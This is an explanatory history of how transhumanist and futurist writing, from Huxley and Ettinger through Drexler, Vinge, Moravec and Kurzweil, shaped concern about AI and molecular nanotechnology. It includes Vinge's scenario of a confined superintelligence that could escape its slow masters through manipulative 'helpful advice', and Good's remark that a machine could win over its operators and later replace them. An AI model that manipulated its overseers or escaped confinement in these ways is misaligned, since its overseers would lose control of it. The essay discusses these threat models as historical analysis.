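# How transhumanist and futurist writing led to concern about AI and molecular nanotechnology

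## What were these writings, and what technologies were they about?

Between about 1985 and 2005, a few scientists, journalists and novelists wrote that people then alive might see machines cleverer than any human, factories that build products molecule by molecule, and medicine that could end ageing. Most of these writers, and most of their readers, looked forward to these changes. The readers met through cryonics organisations, magazines and early internet mailing lists, and some later became the first people to work full time on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). This history raises the questions of how the books and essays changed their readers, and how far that change spread from a small circle of enthusiasts to the institutes, companies and funders that now work on AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from advanced AI.

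### Transhumanism and cryonics

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and fixed intelligence. For example, a transhumanist might want a drug that stops ageing altogether, not just a cure for one disease of old age.

The British biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" with a five-page essay, *Transhumanism* (1957). He wrote that humanity had become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", and could not refuse the job. He thought the species could now transcend itself as a whole. The means he proposed were modest by later standards, and included better education, techniques of spiritual development, a check on population growth, and towns that were not ugly. He mentioned neither computers nor any plan to abolish death, and he wanted "man remaining man". *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism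 and the History of Transhumanism* (Ingrid Dunér, 2025) describes his project as an attempt at a "religion for the future" and traces the same mode of thinking into the transhumanists of the 1970s to 1990s. They do seem to have shared his ambition, but they did not adopt most of his programme.

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. When a patient dies of cancer, for example, a waiting team cools the body and stores it in liquid nitrogen, in the hope that doctors in a later century can cure the cancer and repair the damage from freezing. Robert Ettinger, a physics and mathematics teacher from Michigan, started the movement with *The Prospect of Immortality*. He printed a short version himself in 1962, according to the Cryonics Society, and Doubleday published the full book in 1964. He argued that death is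 usually gradual, so future technology may be able to repair a body frozen soon enough after the heart stops. The website Biostasis traces his idea to a 1931 magazine story, which he read at twelve, about a professor whose chilled body orbits the Earth until aliens revive him.

Few scientists believed that frozen people could be revived. The historian Jill Lepore, in *The Iceman*, reports a consensus that a thawed corpse turns to mush, and adds that even perfect repair of the cells would leave a cadaver. The first person was frozen in 1966, but the freezing went badly and the body was buried a few months later. Some readers were still won over at once. One of them, Linda Chamberlain, had assumed that the dead simply turn to dust, and she described her reaction to Broadly as "Holy Tamales! Maybe not!" She later helped to found Alcor, a cryonics organisation.

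### Molecular nanotechnology

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation co-founded by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, presents Drexler's work as an elaboration of that question. Drexler (1986) developed the idea in his book *Engines of Creation*. Molecular nanotechnology, or molecular manufacturing, is his proposal to build objects by using mechanical control to position molecules. Industry today handles matter in bulk, by melting, sawing, pounding and etching it, without controlling where individual atoms go. Coal and diamond are both carbon and differ only in how their atoms are arranged, so a machine that could place each carbon atom could in principle turn coal into diamond. The Foresight Institute compares the technology to an automated factory with conveyor belts and robot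 arms, but a million times smaller and a million times faster.

The central device is the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that builds other structures by positioning reactive molecules. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, summarise Drexler's 1986 version as a factory smaller than a living cell, with about a million atoms and up to ten thousand moving parts. An assembler is itself an arrangement of atoms, so it could build copies of itself, which would make it a replicator. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The meaning of "nanotechnology" has since changed. As Drexler (2006) recalled in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, researchers already working on thin coatings, small particles and advanced transistors found that interest in their work multiplied once they called it nanotechnology, and most work now called nanotechnology is of that sort.

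### Superintelligence, the singularity and existential risk

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. It would outdo the best physicists, novelists and generals, each at their own work. A chess program that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it excels only at chess.

The classic statement of the "intelligence explosion" comes from a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same again, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. This passage made the paper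 famous, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

Suppose that a human team takes two years to design the first such machine, and that each machine designs its successor in half the time its own design took. The design times are 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, and their sum never exceeds four years, however many generations follow. Now suppose that each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last. The two effects cancel, so every generation takes two years and progress does not speed up. Good's argument gives a reason to think that machines could take over the designing, but it does not settle which of these two cases would follow, and much of the later disagreement about speed is about that question.

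*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good called it the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. People who quote him often leave out that condition. He thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, but it wasn't. His guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks better, since the leading AI systems now use artificial neural networks.

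*AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2012), starts its timeline well before Good, in 1863, when Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and proposed destroying them all. By 1970 Good was asking for an association to consider safeguards, but nobody founded one for at least twenty years. He had also seen that a power switch might not be a safeguard, because a clever enough machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. The fear is older than the books of the 1980s, but it had no organised following before them.

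The singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable or, depending on the author, changes it beyond recognition. For Vinge it was the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". An economist can forecast next year's wheat harvest by assuming that farmers and consumers will behave much as they did this year, but no such assumption is safe past the singularity. Some later writers, including Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treat the singularity and Good's intelligence explosion as the same thing. Vinge's concept was broader, and he listed four ways to reach the singularity: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

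An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid that kills everybody would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that can never end, even though people survive it. An earthquake that kills a million people would not be existential, because the rest of humanity would recover.

### The main works

The authors had different occupations. Hans Moravec built robots, Ed Regis wrote about science for general readers, Ben Bova wrote science fiction, Ray Kurzweil was an inventor, Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Nick Bostrom was a philosopher.

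| Year | Work | Author | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | *Engines of Creation* | Drexler | Molecular machines will transform manufacturing, medicine and war |
| 1988 | *Mind Children* | Moravec | Robots will overtake people and become their heirs |
| 1990 | *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* | Regis | A reporter's tour of cryonicists, nanotechnologists and space enthusiasts |
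| 1993 | *The Coming Technological Singularity* | Vinge | Superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the end of the human era soon after |
| 1996 | *Moonrise* | Bova | A novel about a Moon base that depends on nanomachines |
| 1999 | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | Kurzweil | Computers will pass human intelligence and people will merge with them |
| 2000 | "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in *Wired* | Joy | Researchers should give up the most dangerous technologies |
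| 2002 | "Existential Risks" | Bostrom | Defines the term and sorts the ways in which it could happen |
| 2005 | *The Singularity Is Near* | Kurzweil | Puts the singularity at 2045 |

Joy and Bostrom, who wrote later than the others, wrote mainly to warn of the dangers. The earlier works also discussed them. Drexler's book had a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", and Vinge's essay was subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era".

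### Why the same people read all of them

Drexler explained why somebody who wanted to freeze the dead should also care about chemistry at the scale of single molecules, and about computers that design things, in a talk to a life-extension meeting at Lake Tahoe on 25 May 1985. Alcor's magazine *Cryonics* printed the talk that winter.

In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, Drexler (1985) argued that because freezing injures cells, any method of preserving people with near-term technology would probably need cell repair to reverse it. Even if doctors could thaw a mammal alive, he said, it would be very sick, and he would want his own contract to require his keepers to wait for good repair machines. The idea does not depend on a present cure, because a frozen patient can wait. In *A Door to the Future*, a chapter of *Engines of Creation*, he wrote that the procedure has two parts,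 "of which we must master only one", since people now have to preserve the patient but others can work out the revival later.

Ettinger had written about repairing cells molecule by molecule before Drexler thought of it. As a student, Drexler had looked into cryonics and decided that its advocates were probably "a bunch of crazies". Years later, while studying molecular machines for other reasons, he worked out that they might repair frozen tissue. He then found the same idea, without the numbers, in Ettinger's book in the MIT library.

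Drexler's numbers were mostly about the computers that cell repair would need. A healthy cell builds a new cell by following a fixed program, without having to analyse its surroundings. Damage differs from cell to cell, so a machine for general repair would need a computer on the spot to recognise complicated patterns of molecules and select a response. Drexler estimated that such a computer would fit inside a cell. Wires on the chips of a few years earlier were about three microns wide. A mechanical computer could send signals along rods of carbon atoms about three ångströms thick, which is ten thousand times thinner. Shrinking a device by that factor in all three dimensions reduces its volume a trillionfold. At that scale, a processor like the one in the Apple Macintosh of the day would take up less than a thousandth of a cubic micron, so about a thousand would fit into the volume of a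 bacterium and about a million into that of a human cell.

For the remaining steps, Drexler relied on precedents from biology: white blood cells move through tissue, viruses get into cells, antibodies recognise particular molecules, and digestive enzymes take molecules apart. The coordinated process has no natural precedent, and he claimed only that his sketch made the idea plausible. It also depends on freezing leaving a person's memories intact in some form, because no machine can restore information that is gone. Drexler thought that memory seemed to be stored in "fairly robust structures".

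AI enters the argument at the design stage, where the reasoning is looser. A machine that can mend any cell in a human body is far harder to design than anything engineers had built. Drexler expected computer-aided design and robotics to start shortening the work in about twenty years, give or take ten. He also expected that by the time cell repair machines existed, there would be automated engineering systems working about a million times faster than human engineers, a figure he took from comparing the speed of nerve cells with that of electronics. He did not say that human engineers could never manage the design unaided. Cryonics does not strictly need AI, since a frozen patient can wait for centuries. But living readers who hoped to see the results themselves did need it, because a fast artificial engineer could bring cell repair much sooner.

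Nanotechnology was also expected to help AI. In his foreword to *Engines of Creation*, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky suggested that tiny manufactured parts could make up intelligent machines, perhaps with trillions of devices working in parallel. Nanotechnology would then provide hardware for AI, AI would help design nanotechnology, and the two together were expected to make it possible to revive people who had been frozen. Readers who accepted one of these ideas had a reason to take the next seriously, but each step also added to the risk of error. Minsky made a similar point when he compared forecasting to building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning".

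Drexler also brought the audiences together on purpose. He told the cryonicists that asking people outright whether they wanted to avoid death met massive resistance, and he recommended an indirect approach. When he spoke to space enthusiasts, he described molecular machines and left out life extension, trusting them to reach it on their own. At MIT he taught a four-day seminar on nanotechnology, with one day on cell repair, and he reported that members of the study group there had become "intellectually convinced immortalists, as a side effect". This is Drexler's own account of technical people who had chosen to attend, so it is weak evidence of how the wider public would have reacted. In the same talk to the cryonicists, he also said that replicators could serve as a nastier form of germ warfare and that the strategic stakes were greater than those of nuclear weapons.

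## What did Eric Drexler argue about self-replicating machines and machine intelligence?

Drexler began *Engines of Creation* with the molecular machines in living cells, which show that programmable molecular machinery is possible. Ribosomes make proteins by joining amino acids in the order encoded by a strand of RNA. Many proteins are themselves machines, such as the rotary motors that drive a bacterium's tail. Drexler expected engineers to design their own proteins first, then use protein machines to build others from tougher materials, and eventually build assemblers.

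An assembler would work much like an industrial robot arm. It would pick up a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and hold it there until a bond forms. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react wherever they happen to collide. Freitas and Merkle explain that the arm could also supply energy, by pushing, for reactions that do not happen by themselves. Drexler thought assemblers could make almost anything that the laws of nature allow, but he admitted that they "will not be able to build everything that could exist", because some structures, like a stone arch, fall down unless all their parts are already in place.

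To copy itself, an assembler needs an arm, stored instructions and a simple computer to follow them. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler estimated that the computer would take about 100 million atoms and the whole machine fewer than 150 million, which he raised to a billion to leave a wide margin for error. He assumed that the arm places a million atoms a second. He reckoned the arm to be fifty million times shorter than a human one, so in proportion this is like a person moving an arm about once a minute. At a million atoms a second, placing a billion takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly seventeen minutes, which is about as fast as some bacteria divide.

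### The arithmetic of copying

Each replicator takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and each copy then does the same, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings, which turn one replicator into 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736. If only the first replicator made copies, it would make 36 in that time.

Measured by mass, little has happened by then, but much happens soon afterwards. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms.

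| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg |
| 10 hours | 36 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours 20 minutes | 138 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | 7 × 10²⁴ kg, more than the Earth |

Drexler set his example in a bottle of chemicals, and he pointed out that the chemicals would run out long before the end. This growth made replicators attractive for manufacturing. Wood and potatoes are cheap because trees and potato plants build themselves, and replicators could likewise make other goods cheap. A factory owner would need only one assembler to start, and would then pay for little beyond raw materials, energy and design. Assemblers would also build the cell repair machines that interested the cryonicists, in the enormous numbers that a human body requires.

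Outside the bottle, self-replicating machines could feed on living things. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, blow about like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People who followed the subject called this the grey goo problem. The replicators need not be grey or gooey. Drexler explained that the name emphasizes that machines able to wipe out life might be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass". Writers had worried about self-replicating machines since the 1910s, according to Freitas and Merkle, but Drexler was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular ones.

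### What would slow the replicators down

Freitas published the first systematic calculation of the limits fourteen years later, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" is his word for the eating of an ecosystem.

Ordinary rock is fairly safe from replicators because it holds so little usable energy. Natural radioactivity in the crust supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the nanomachine designs of the time needed at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. This rules out the last row of the table. Living matter, however, provides both carbon and fuel. Freitas put the total mass of living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, with enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of diamond-like replicators. At Drexler's pace, one replicator and its copies would reach that mass in 106 doublings, or 29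 hours. Freitas thought that a machine stripped down for copying might replicate in 100 seconds, which would shorten the total to about two hours.

He then dropped the assumption of ideal conditions. Replicators that escaped from one place and travelled on a wind of ten metres a second would need about a month to cover the globe. That delay would help defenders against a single leak, but an attacker who seeded 10,000 sites could cut it to six hours. A shortage of materials would be harder to overcome. The published designs were 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, while the human body is about 0.2 per cent, so a lack of sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower unless someone found a design that needed less. Replicators might also run short of energy, because diamond-like structures hold more energy than the plants they would be made from.

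The tightest limit is heat. Freitas assumed that the replicators would give off about 100 million joules for each kilogram they processed, so consuming the whole biosphere would release 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates depends on its temperature *T*, in kelvins:

*P* = 4π*R*²εσ*T*⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ watts

Here *R* is the Earth's radius, ε is a number close to 1 that describes how well the surface radiates, and σ is a physical constant. Sunlight delivers 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, which balances the equation at 281 kelvins. At 285 kelvins, the Earth radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives. Dividing 5 × 10²³ joules by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly twenty months.

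Freitas chose four degrees because climate scientists would notice that much warming immediately. Faster replicators would be detected sooner, and past a certain speed their heat would destroy the material they feed on. By the same equation, a twelve-day conversion would heat the average surface to the boiling point of water, and a one-day conversion would heat it to about 400°C, well above the temperature at which wood catches fire. Drexler's "matter of days" therefore looks wrong for machines that waste energy at this rate.

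But the answer depends on the figure of 100 million joules. Drexler had calculated in 1992 that very efficient processes might release a thousandth as much heat, in which case the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas replied that nobody had a design for such a machine, and that a replicator able to digest every kind of living tissue would probably be wasteful. This is a reasonable guess about early machines, but no law of physics requires later ones to be wasteful.

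In the notice *Thinking about nanotech accidents*, the Foresight Institute asked attendees of one of its meetings to read the paper first. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for optimistic transhumanists, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for hard numbers in a debate "too often about generalities", although he also had "a number of concerns".

### Machines that do engineering

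Drexler devoted a chapter to artificial intelligence. He distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with people, and focused mostly on the technical kind. A program could design a better pump, for example, without being able to hold a conversation. He emphasized Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that developed its own rules of thumb. Lenat had used it to design a fleet that won a space-war game tournament and to invent a new kind of microelectronic device.

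Drexler estimated that automated engineers would work about a million times faster than human ones. A year lasts about 32 million seconds, so such a machine would get through a year of an engineer's thinking in 32 seconds and a thirty-year career in sixteen minutes. It would outpace human engineers even if its ideas were no better than theirs.

Drexler expected AI and assemblers to hasten each other, because AI would help to design assemblers and assemblers would build faster computers for AI. The Foresight Institute later gave an economic reason for linking the two. When a factory can make nearly anything cheaply, design may become the largest cost, which would make machines that can design very valuable. Drexler also argued that engineers could begin before any assembler existed, by using computers to design devices they would later be able to build. He called this "design-ahead", and it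 meant that finished designs might be ready by the time the first assembler worked.

This loop resembles Good's intelligence explosion, but it also requires building and testing physical devices. Thinking a million times faster saves little time if the next step is an experiment that takes a month. Assemblers could remove much of this delay by building and testing small devices very quickly, but somebody would have to make the first assembler. Until then, AI would speed up the calculations but leave the laboratory work almost as slow as before. Drexler's reasoning is therefore more convincing about how fast progress would be after the first assembler than about how soon that assembler would arrive.

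### Accidents, enemies and active shields

Drexler opened the chapter "Engines of Destruction" by warning that replicating assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". A columnist for the home-computing magazine COMPUTE! (1987) noted that Drexler spent the second half of his book on ways to contain the power he described in the first half. The columnist found the case compelling and concluded that "we'd better be on the lookout".

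Drexler wrote that humanity could not risk certain kinds of accident with replicating assemblers, but that careful engineers could guard against them. He proposed limited assemblers, which could make only certain products and could not copy themselves. For research, he proposed tiny sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anybody tried to break in. Freitas later added that a replicator able to live off the whole biosphere would be very hard to build, and "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident".

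None of this helps against people who want their machines to spread. Drexler argued that devastating the Earth with nuclear bombs would require rare isotopes and a lot of special equipment, while doing it with replicators would require only a single speck made of common elements. He also worried about subtler weapons and about governments. Rulers have always needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers, which gives the population some power over them. A state with assemblers and capable AI could do without all three, and might then treat its people as it pleased or get rid of them.

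The first power to build self-replicating machines would have a great advantage, because its arsenal could grow by doubling. In theory, a one-day lead would allow 86 doublings. Shortages of material and energy would stop the growth far earlier, but the leader would need only enough doublings to outproduce its rivals, and might reach that point before any rival had a working machine. Drexler feared that this prospect would tempt a state to attack, or its rivals to attack first.

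Drexler thought a ban on the technology would fail. Biologists, chemists and computer makers were all moving towards assemblers in pursuit of things like better drugs and faster chips, so a government would have to forbid large parts of ordinary science. Inspectors could not easily find a small laboratory, and if the democracies stopped, someone else would build assemblers first. The futures-studies group Foresight International, in its review *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, summarised his advice as being that since people cannot slow the pace of change, they must encourage the growth of foresight. Freitas and Merkle later made the same case, arguing that attempts to block the research would fail and would make the world more dangerous, because they would mainly hold back responsible groups working on defences.

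Drexler's argument against a ban works only if reckless groups would carry on after careful ones stopped, because a ban that slowed everyone equally would also give the defenders more time. He had some grounds for expecting reckless groups to evade a ban, since assembler research would need no huge plants or rare materials for inspectors to watch. But this was a political judgement, and he could not support it with the kind of calculation he used for molecular machines.

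Drexler proposed active shields instead of a ban. These would be automatic defences, made of nanomachines and spread through the environment, that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells deal with germs. He thought passive barriers would be inadequate because they cannot respond to new threats. He wanted cooperating democracies to keep the lead in the technology, build the shields before anybody could attack, and design them so that they could not be used as weapons.

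Freitas estimated how much monitoring it would take to catch hostile replicators. An attacker might let them multiply quietly to a chosen number, then have them stop copying and start killing, so the best time to catch them is before the switch. If monitoring robots visited each of the roughly 3 × 10²⁶ plant and animal cells on Earth about once a year and spent 100 seconds on each, the task would need about 10²¹ robots. Together they would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about a thousandth of the power that people generate. In another of his scenarios, airborne replicators blot out the Sun. Observers who noticed them only when the sky had darkened by one per cent would have three and a half hours to act, although sensitive dust monitors could give earlier warning.

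All the scenarios that Freitas examined seemed to allow early detection, but only by somebody who was already watching with machines as advanced as the attacker's. Such monitoring would also mean putting robots inside every living thing. Freitas and Merkle discuss Bill Joy's fear that a shield could suffer something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was meant to protect. Somebody also has to master the dangerous technology before they can build the shield, so the plan requires the right people to win the race that Drexler feared.

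### The Foresight Institute and its guidelines

Drexler did not expect chemists or generals to prepare for these technologies unprompted, and the early reception of his book gave him little reason to. The book received only two major reviews, and the *New York Times* reviewer doubted that the revolution would come soon. Kurt Mislow, a chemist at Princeton, said it was "like science fiction". In 1986 Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to spread understanding of the coming technologies and help people prepare for them. The institute held conferences and published newsletters, and it took an interest in AI from the start.

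Much later, on 19–21 February 1999, the Foresight Institute held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines for developers. The participants included Drexler, Peterson, Ralph Merkle, Neil Jacobstein, the programmer Mark Miller and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. In the conference abstract *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein described the purpose as supporting the active development of molecular nanotechnology while minimising the risks. The participants wanted the technology to succeed and wrote rules that would let it go ahead.

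The June 2000 draft stated that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Developers could meet this rule by making a replicator depend on an artificial "vitamin", a component that does not occur in nature. They could also encrypt its instructions so that any copying error would scramble the whole plan, which would prevent the machines from evolving. The encyclopedia article *Molecular assembler* describes another recommendation, the "broadcast architecture", in which replicators carry no complete instructions and receive each step from a central computer. Unplugging the computer stops the copying. Freitas and Merkle call such designs inherently safe because the operator can physically separate the replicator from something it needs.

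These rules are sensible for honest developers, but they were voluntary, and a saboteur would ignore them. They also applied to machines that nobody could build, whereas the biologists who met in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA could already do the experiments. Jacobstein planned to ask in his talk whether there was even justification for the guidelines' claim that self-replicating assemblers are feasible.

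### Factories instead of free-living replicators

By then Drexler had largely stopped relying on replicators that float in a liquid. In *Nanosystems*, his technical book of 1992, he described a factory in which rows of fixed machines do the work. Freitas and Merkle explain its principle, convergent assembly. Molecular machines make tiny blocks, larger machines join these into bigger blocks, and so on up to the finished product. If each part consists of a thousand smaller parts, ten levels are enough to get from molecules to a car, because 1,000¹⁰ is 10³⁰ and a car contains only about 10²⁸ atoms. The factory would make about a kilogram of product an hour. When Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, interviewed Drexler, he still stressed the difference between the capabilities in *Engines of Creation* and those in *Nanosystems*.

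The public had meanwhile taken more notice of grey goo than of factories. In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, tried to correct this with a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". The Foresight Institute announced it to the press in *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). Phoenix and Drexler argued that production could grow exponentially without free-living machines. A desktop factory could make the parts of a second factory, and the two could then make two more. Each factory would be a box fixed in one place, and it would stop without an outside supply of purified chemicals, electric power and instructions.

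A runaway replicator would also have to find raw materials, break down whatever mixture of substances it encountered, power itself and carry a full set of instructions, all within a microscopic device. None of these abilities helps a manufacturer, so no manufacturer has a reason to pay for them. Drexler said that self-replicating machines were not necessary for molecular nanotechnology and were not part of current development plans. The chemist Richard Smalley disputed that assemblers could work at all, but if he was right, runaway assemblers would be impossible too, so the safety argument does not depend on who was right.

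Phoenix and Drexler accepted that the laws of physics allow grey goo and that somebody might build it deliberately, after long and difficult work. Their argument removes most of the danger of an accident but leaves the danger of deliberate misuse roughly as it was in 1986. They were more worried about powerful weapons that cannot replicate, which a compact factory able to double its own capacity could produce in quantities no country has ever had. Phoenix feared that this would lead to an unstable arms race and a devastating war, and he wanted governments to treat that as the main concern and runaway replication as a more distant one.

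## What did Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil predict about machine intelligence, and how have the predictions fared?

Drexler treated machine intelligence mainly as a faster kind of engineer. Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil made it their main subject, and all three predicted when it would arrive. Readers often treat their views as the same, but Kurzweil expected a benevolent merger of people and machines, while Vinge thought the singularity might kill everybody. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) attributes the benevolent vision to all three. The novelist Charles Stross distinguished Vinge's idea from the others. In a talk covered by The Space Review's *The rapture of the wonks*, he said that it "got contaminated with a bunch of other stuff" from Kurzweil and Moravec, whose assumptions he found dubious.

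Vinge argued that nobody can forecast what happens once minds smarter than ours exist. Moravec argued that computers would match the power of the brain, and that robots would then succeed us as our heirs. Kurzweil argued that information technologies improve exponentially and that people would merge with them. If chips stopped improving, Kurzweil's law would fail, but Vinge could still be right that superhuman minds would make the future unpredictable. According to the Alignment Forum, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided the subject slightly differently, into accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good).

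### Vinge: the end of prediction

Vinge based his prediction on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He expected further improvement to lead to machines as intelligent as people, and he had little doubt that somebody would build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards, which would start an intelligence explosion.

Vinge supported this with a comparison to evolution. Under natural selection, a new kind of claw is tested only when animals live or die with it. A person can imagine the claw and reject it within a minute, so people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought machines that could run such mental tests much faster would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals.

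His definition combines a loss of foresight with an event, but one could happen without the other. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, the philosopher Max More, who had founded the mostly libertarian Extropian movement, pointed out that a "prediction horizon" doesn't need a date. As progress accelerates, people can see fewer years ahead, but the horizon also moves forward as they do, like the edge of a car's headlight beam. The arrival of a superintelligence, by contrast, would be an event that historians could date.

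The claim about prediction is also too strong if taken literally. A weak chess player who cannot predict a champion's moves can still predict who will win. When the Extropians discussed Vinge's essay on their mailing list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) considered whether humans could understand posthumans at all. Finney called it an "attractive analogy" that posthumans would be to us as we are to lesser minds. One reason to doubt the analogy is that people, unlike dogs, can write things down, check long arguments step by step and build instruments.

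Vinge asked how bad the period after the singularity could be and answered "pretty bad", with physical extinction as one possibility. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing part of his own argument, which was that the machine Good described would no more be a tool for people than people are tools for rabbits.

Drexler had suggested that people could use such machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge doubted both methods. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about 19,000 years to think for every week that passed for the masters, and could surely find some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Vinge also argued that a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would be less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous one.

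The prisoner in this story has years to work and masters who keep listening. More cautious masters could run the machine for only ten seconds at a time and ask it narrow questions. At the speed Vinge imagined, ten seconds would still give it nearly four months to think, and the masters would get less use out of it, leaving them exposed to the competition he described. Vinge also thought the example understated the problem. He called a human mind running very fast only "weakly superhuman", and thought a "strongly superhuman" mind would differ from ours in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years.

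Vinge had hoped that a safer route would be to improve people with computer networks and brain interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought this would probably be much easier than pure AI. But he found some of the projects he listed frightening too. They could create a sinister elite, and people have aggressive instincts from millions of years of evolution that a machine built from scratch might lack. Twelve years later, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he said that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but was the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe. He added that the singularity could itself be catastrophic.

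### Moravec: robots as heirs

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because researchers understood its function fairly well. The retina's nerve tissue detects edges and movement before the signals reach the brain. Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to do the same job. He judged the whole brain to be about ten thousand times as powerful, which makes ten trillion (10¹³) calculations a second. He extended the trend in computer prices to forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would have this much power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030.

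Moravec expected some human skills to be harder for machines than others. He noted that computers could already do well at adult tasks such as playing draughts, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox, and it still holds, since computers can prove theorems while household robots remain clumsy.

Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years and then to surpass us. He called them our children because they would inherit our culture, though not our genes. He thought some people might become machines too, and imagined a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation.

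Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he still wanted people to build them. He argued that an asteroid, a virus or some other disaster will eventually destroy any culture that stays small. Larger disasters are rarer, so a culture that grows fast enough "has a finite chance of surviving forever". The mathematics is sound. If the risk of destruction stays at 1 per cent a century, the chance of lasting a thousand centuries is about 1 in 23,000. If the risk starts at 1 per cent but growth halves it every century, the risks add up to 2 per cent, so the culture has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

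Moravec counted "culture" as surviving even if the robots carried on without us, so his 98 per cent figure is no reassurance to readers who care about living people or who doubt that the robots would preserve anything of value.

### Kurzweil: exponential curves and a merger

Ray Kurzweil, who had invented reading machines for the blind, based his argument on graphs. According to his law of accelerating returns, an evolving process speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to make the next. Engineers, for example, use one generation of computers to design the next. He accepted that every technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but argued that as it levels off, engineers have more reason to find a replacement, so the overall trend continues. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy in the years since 1900, and found that the number grew through electromechanical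 calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his best-known extrapolation, that the 21st century will bring not 100 years of progress but about 20,000. A year of progress here means a year at the rate of 2000, and Kurzweil assumed that the rate doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the first is worth 20 years, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240:

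10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 10 × 2,046 = 20,460 years

If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. If it doubles every twenty years rather than every ten, Kurzweil's method gives only 1,240 years. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time, and there is no agreed unit of progress for measuring it. Such a unit would require a judgment about how much the telephone, for example, counts relative to penicillin.

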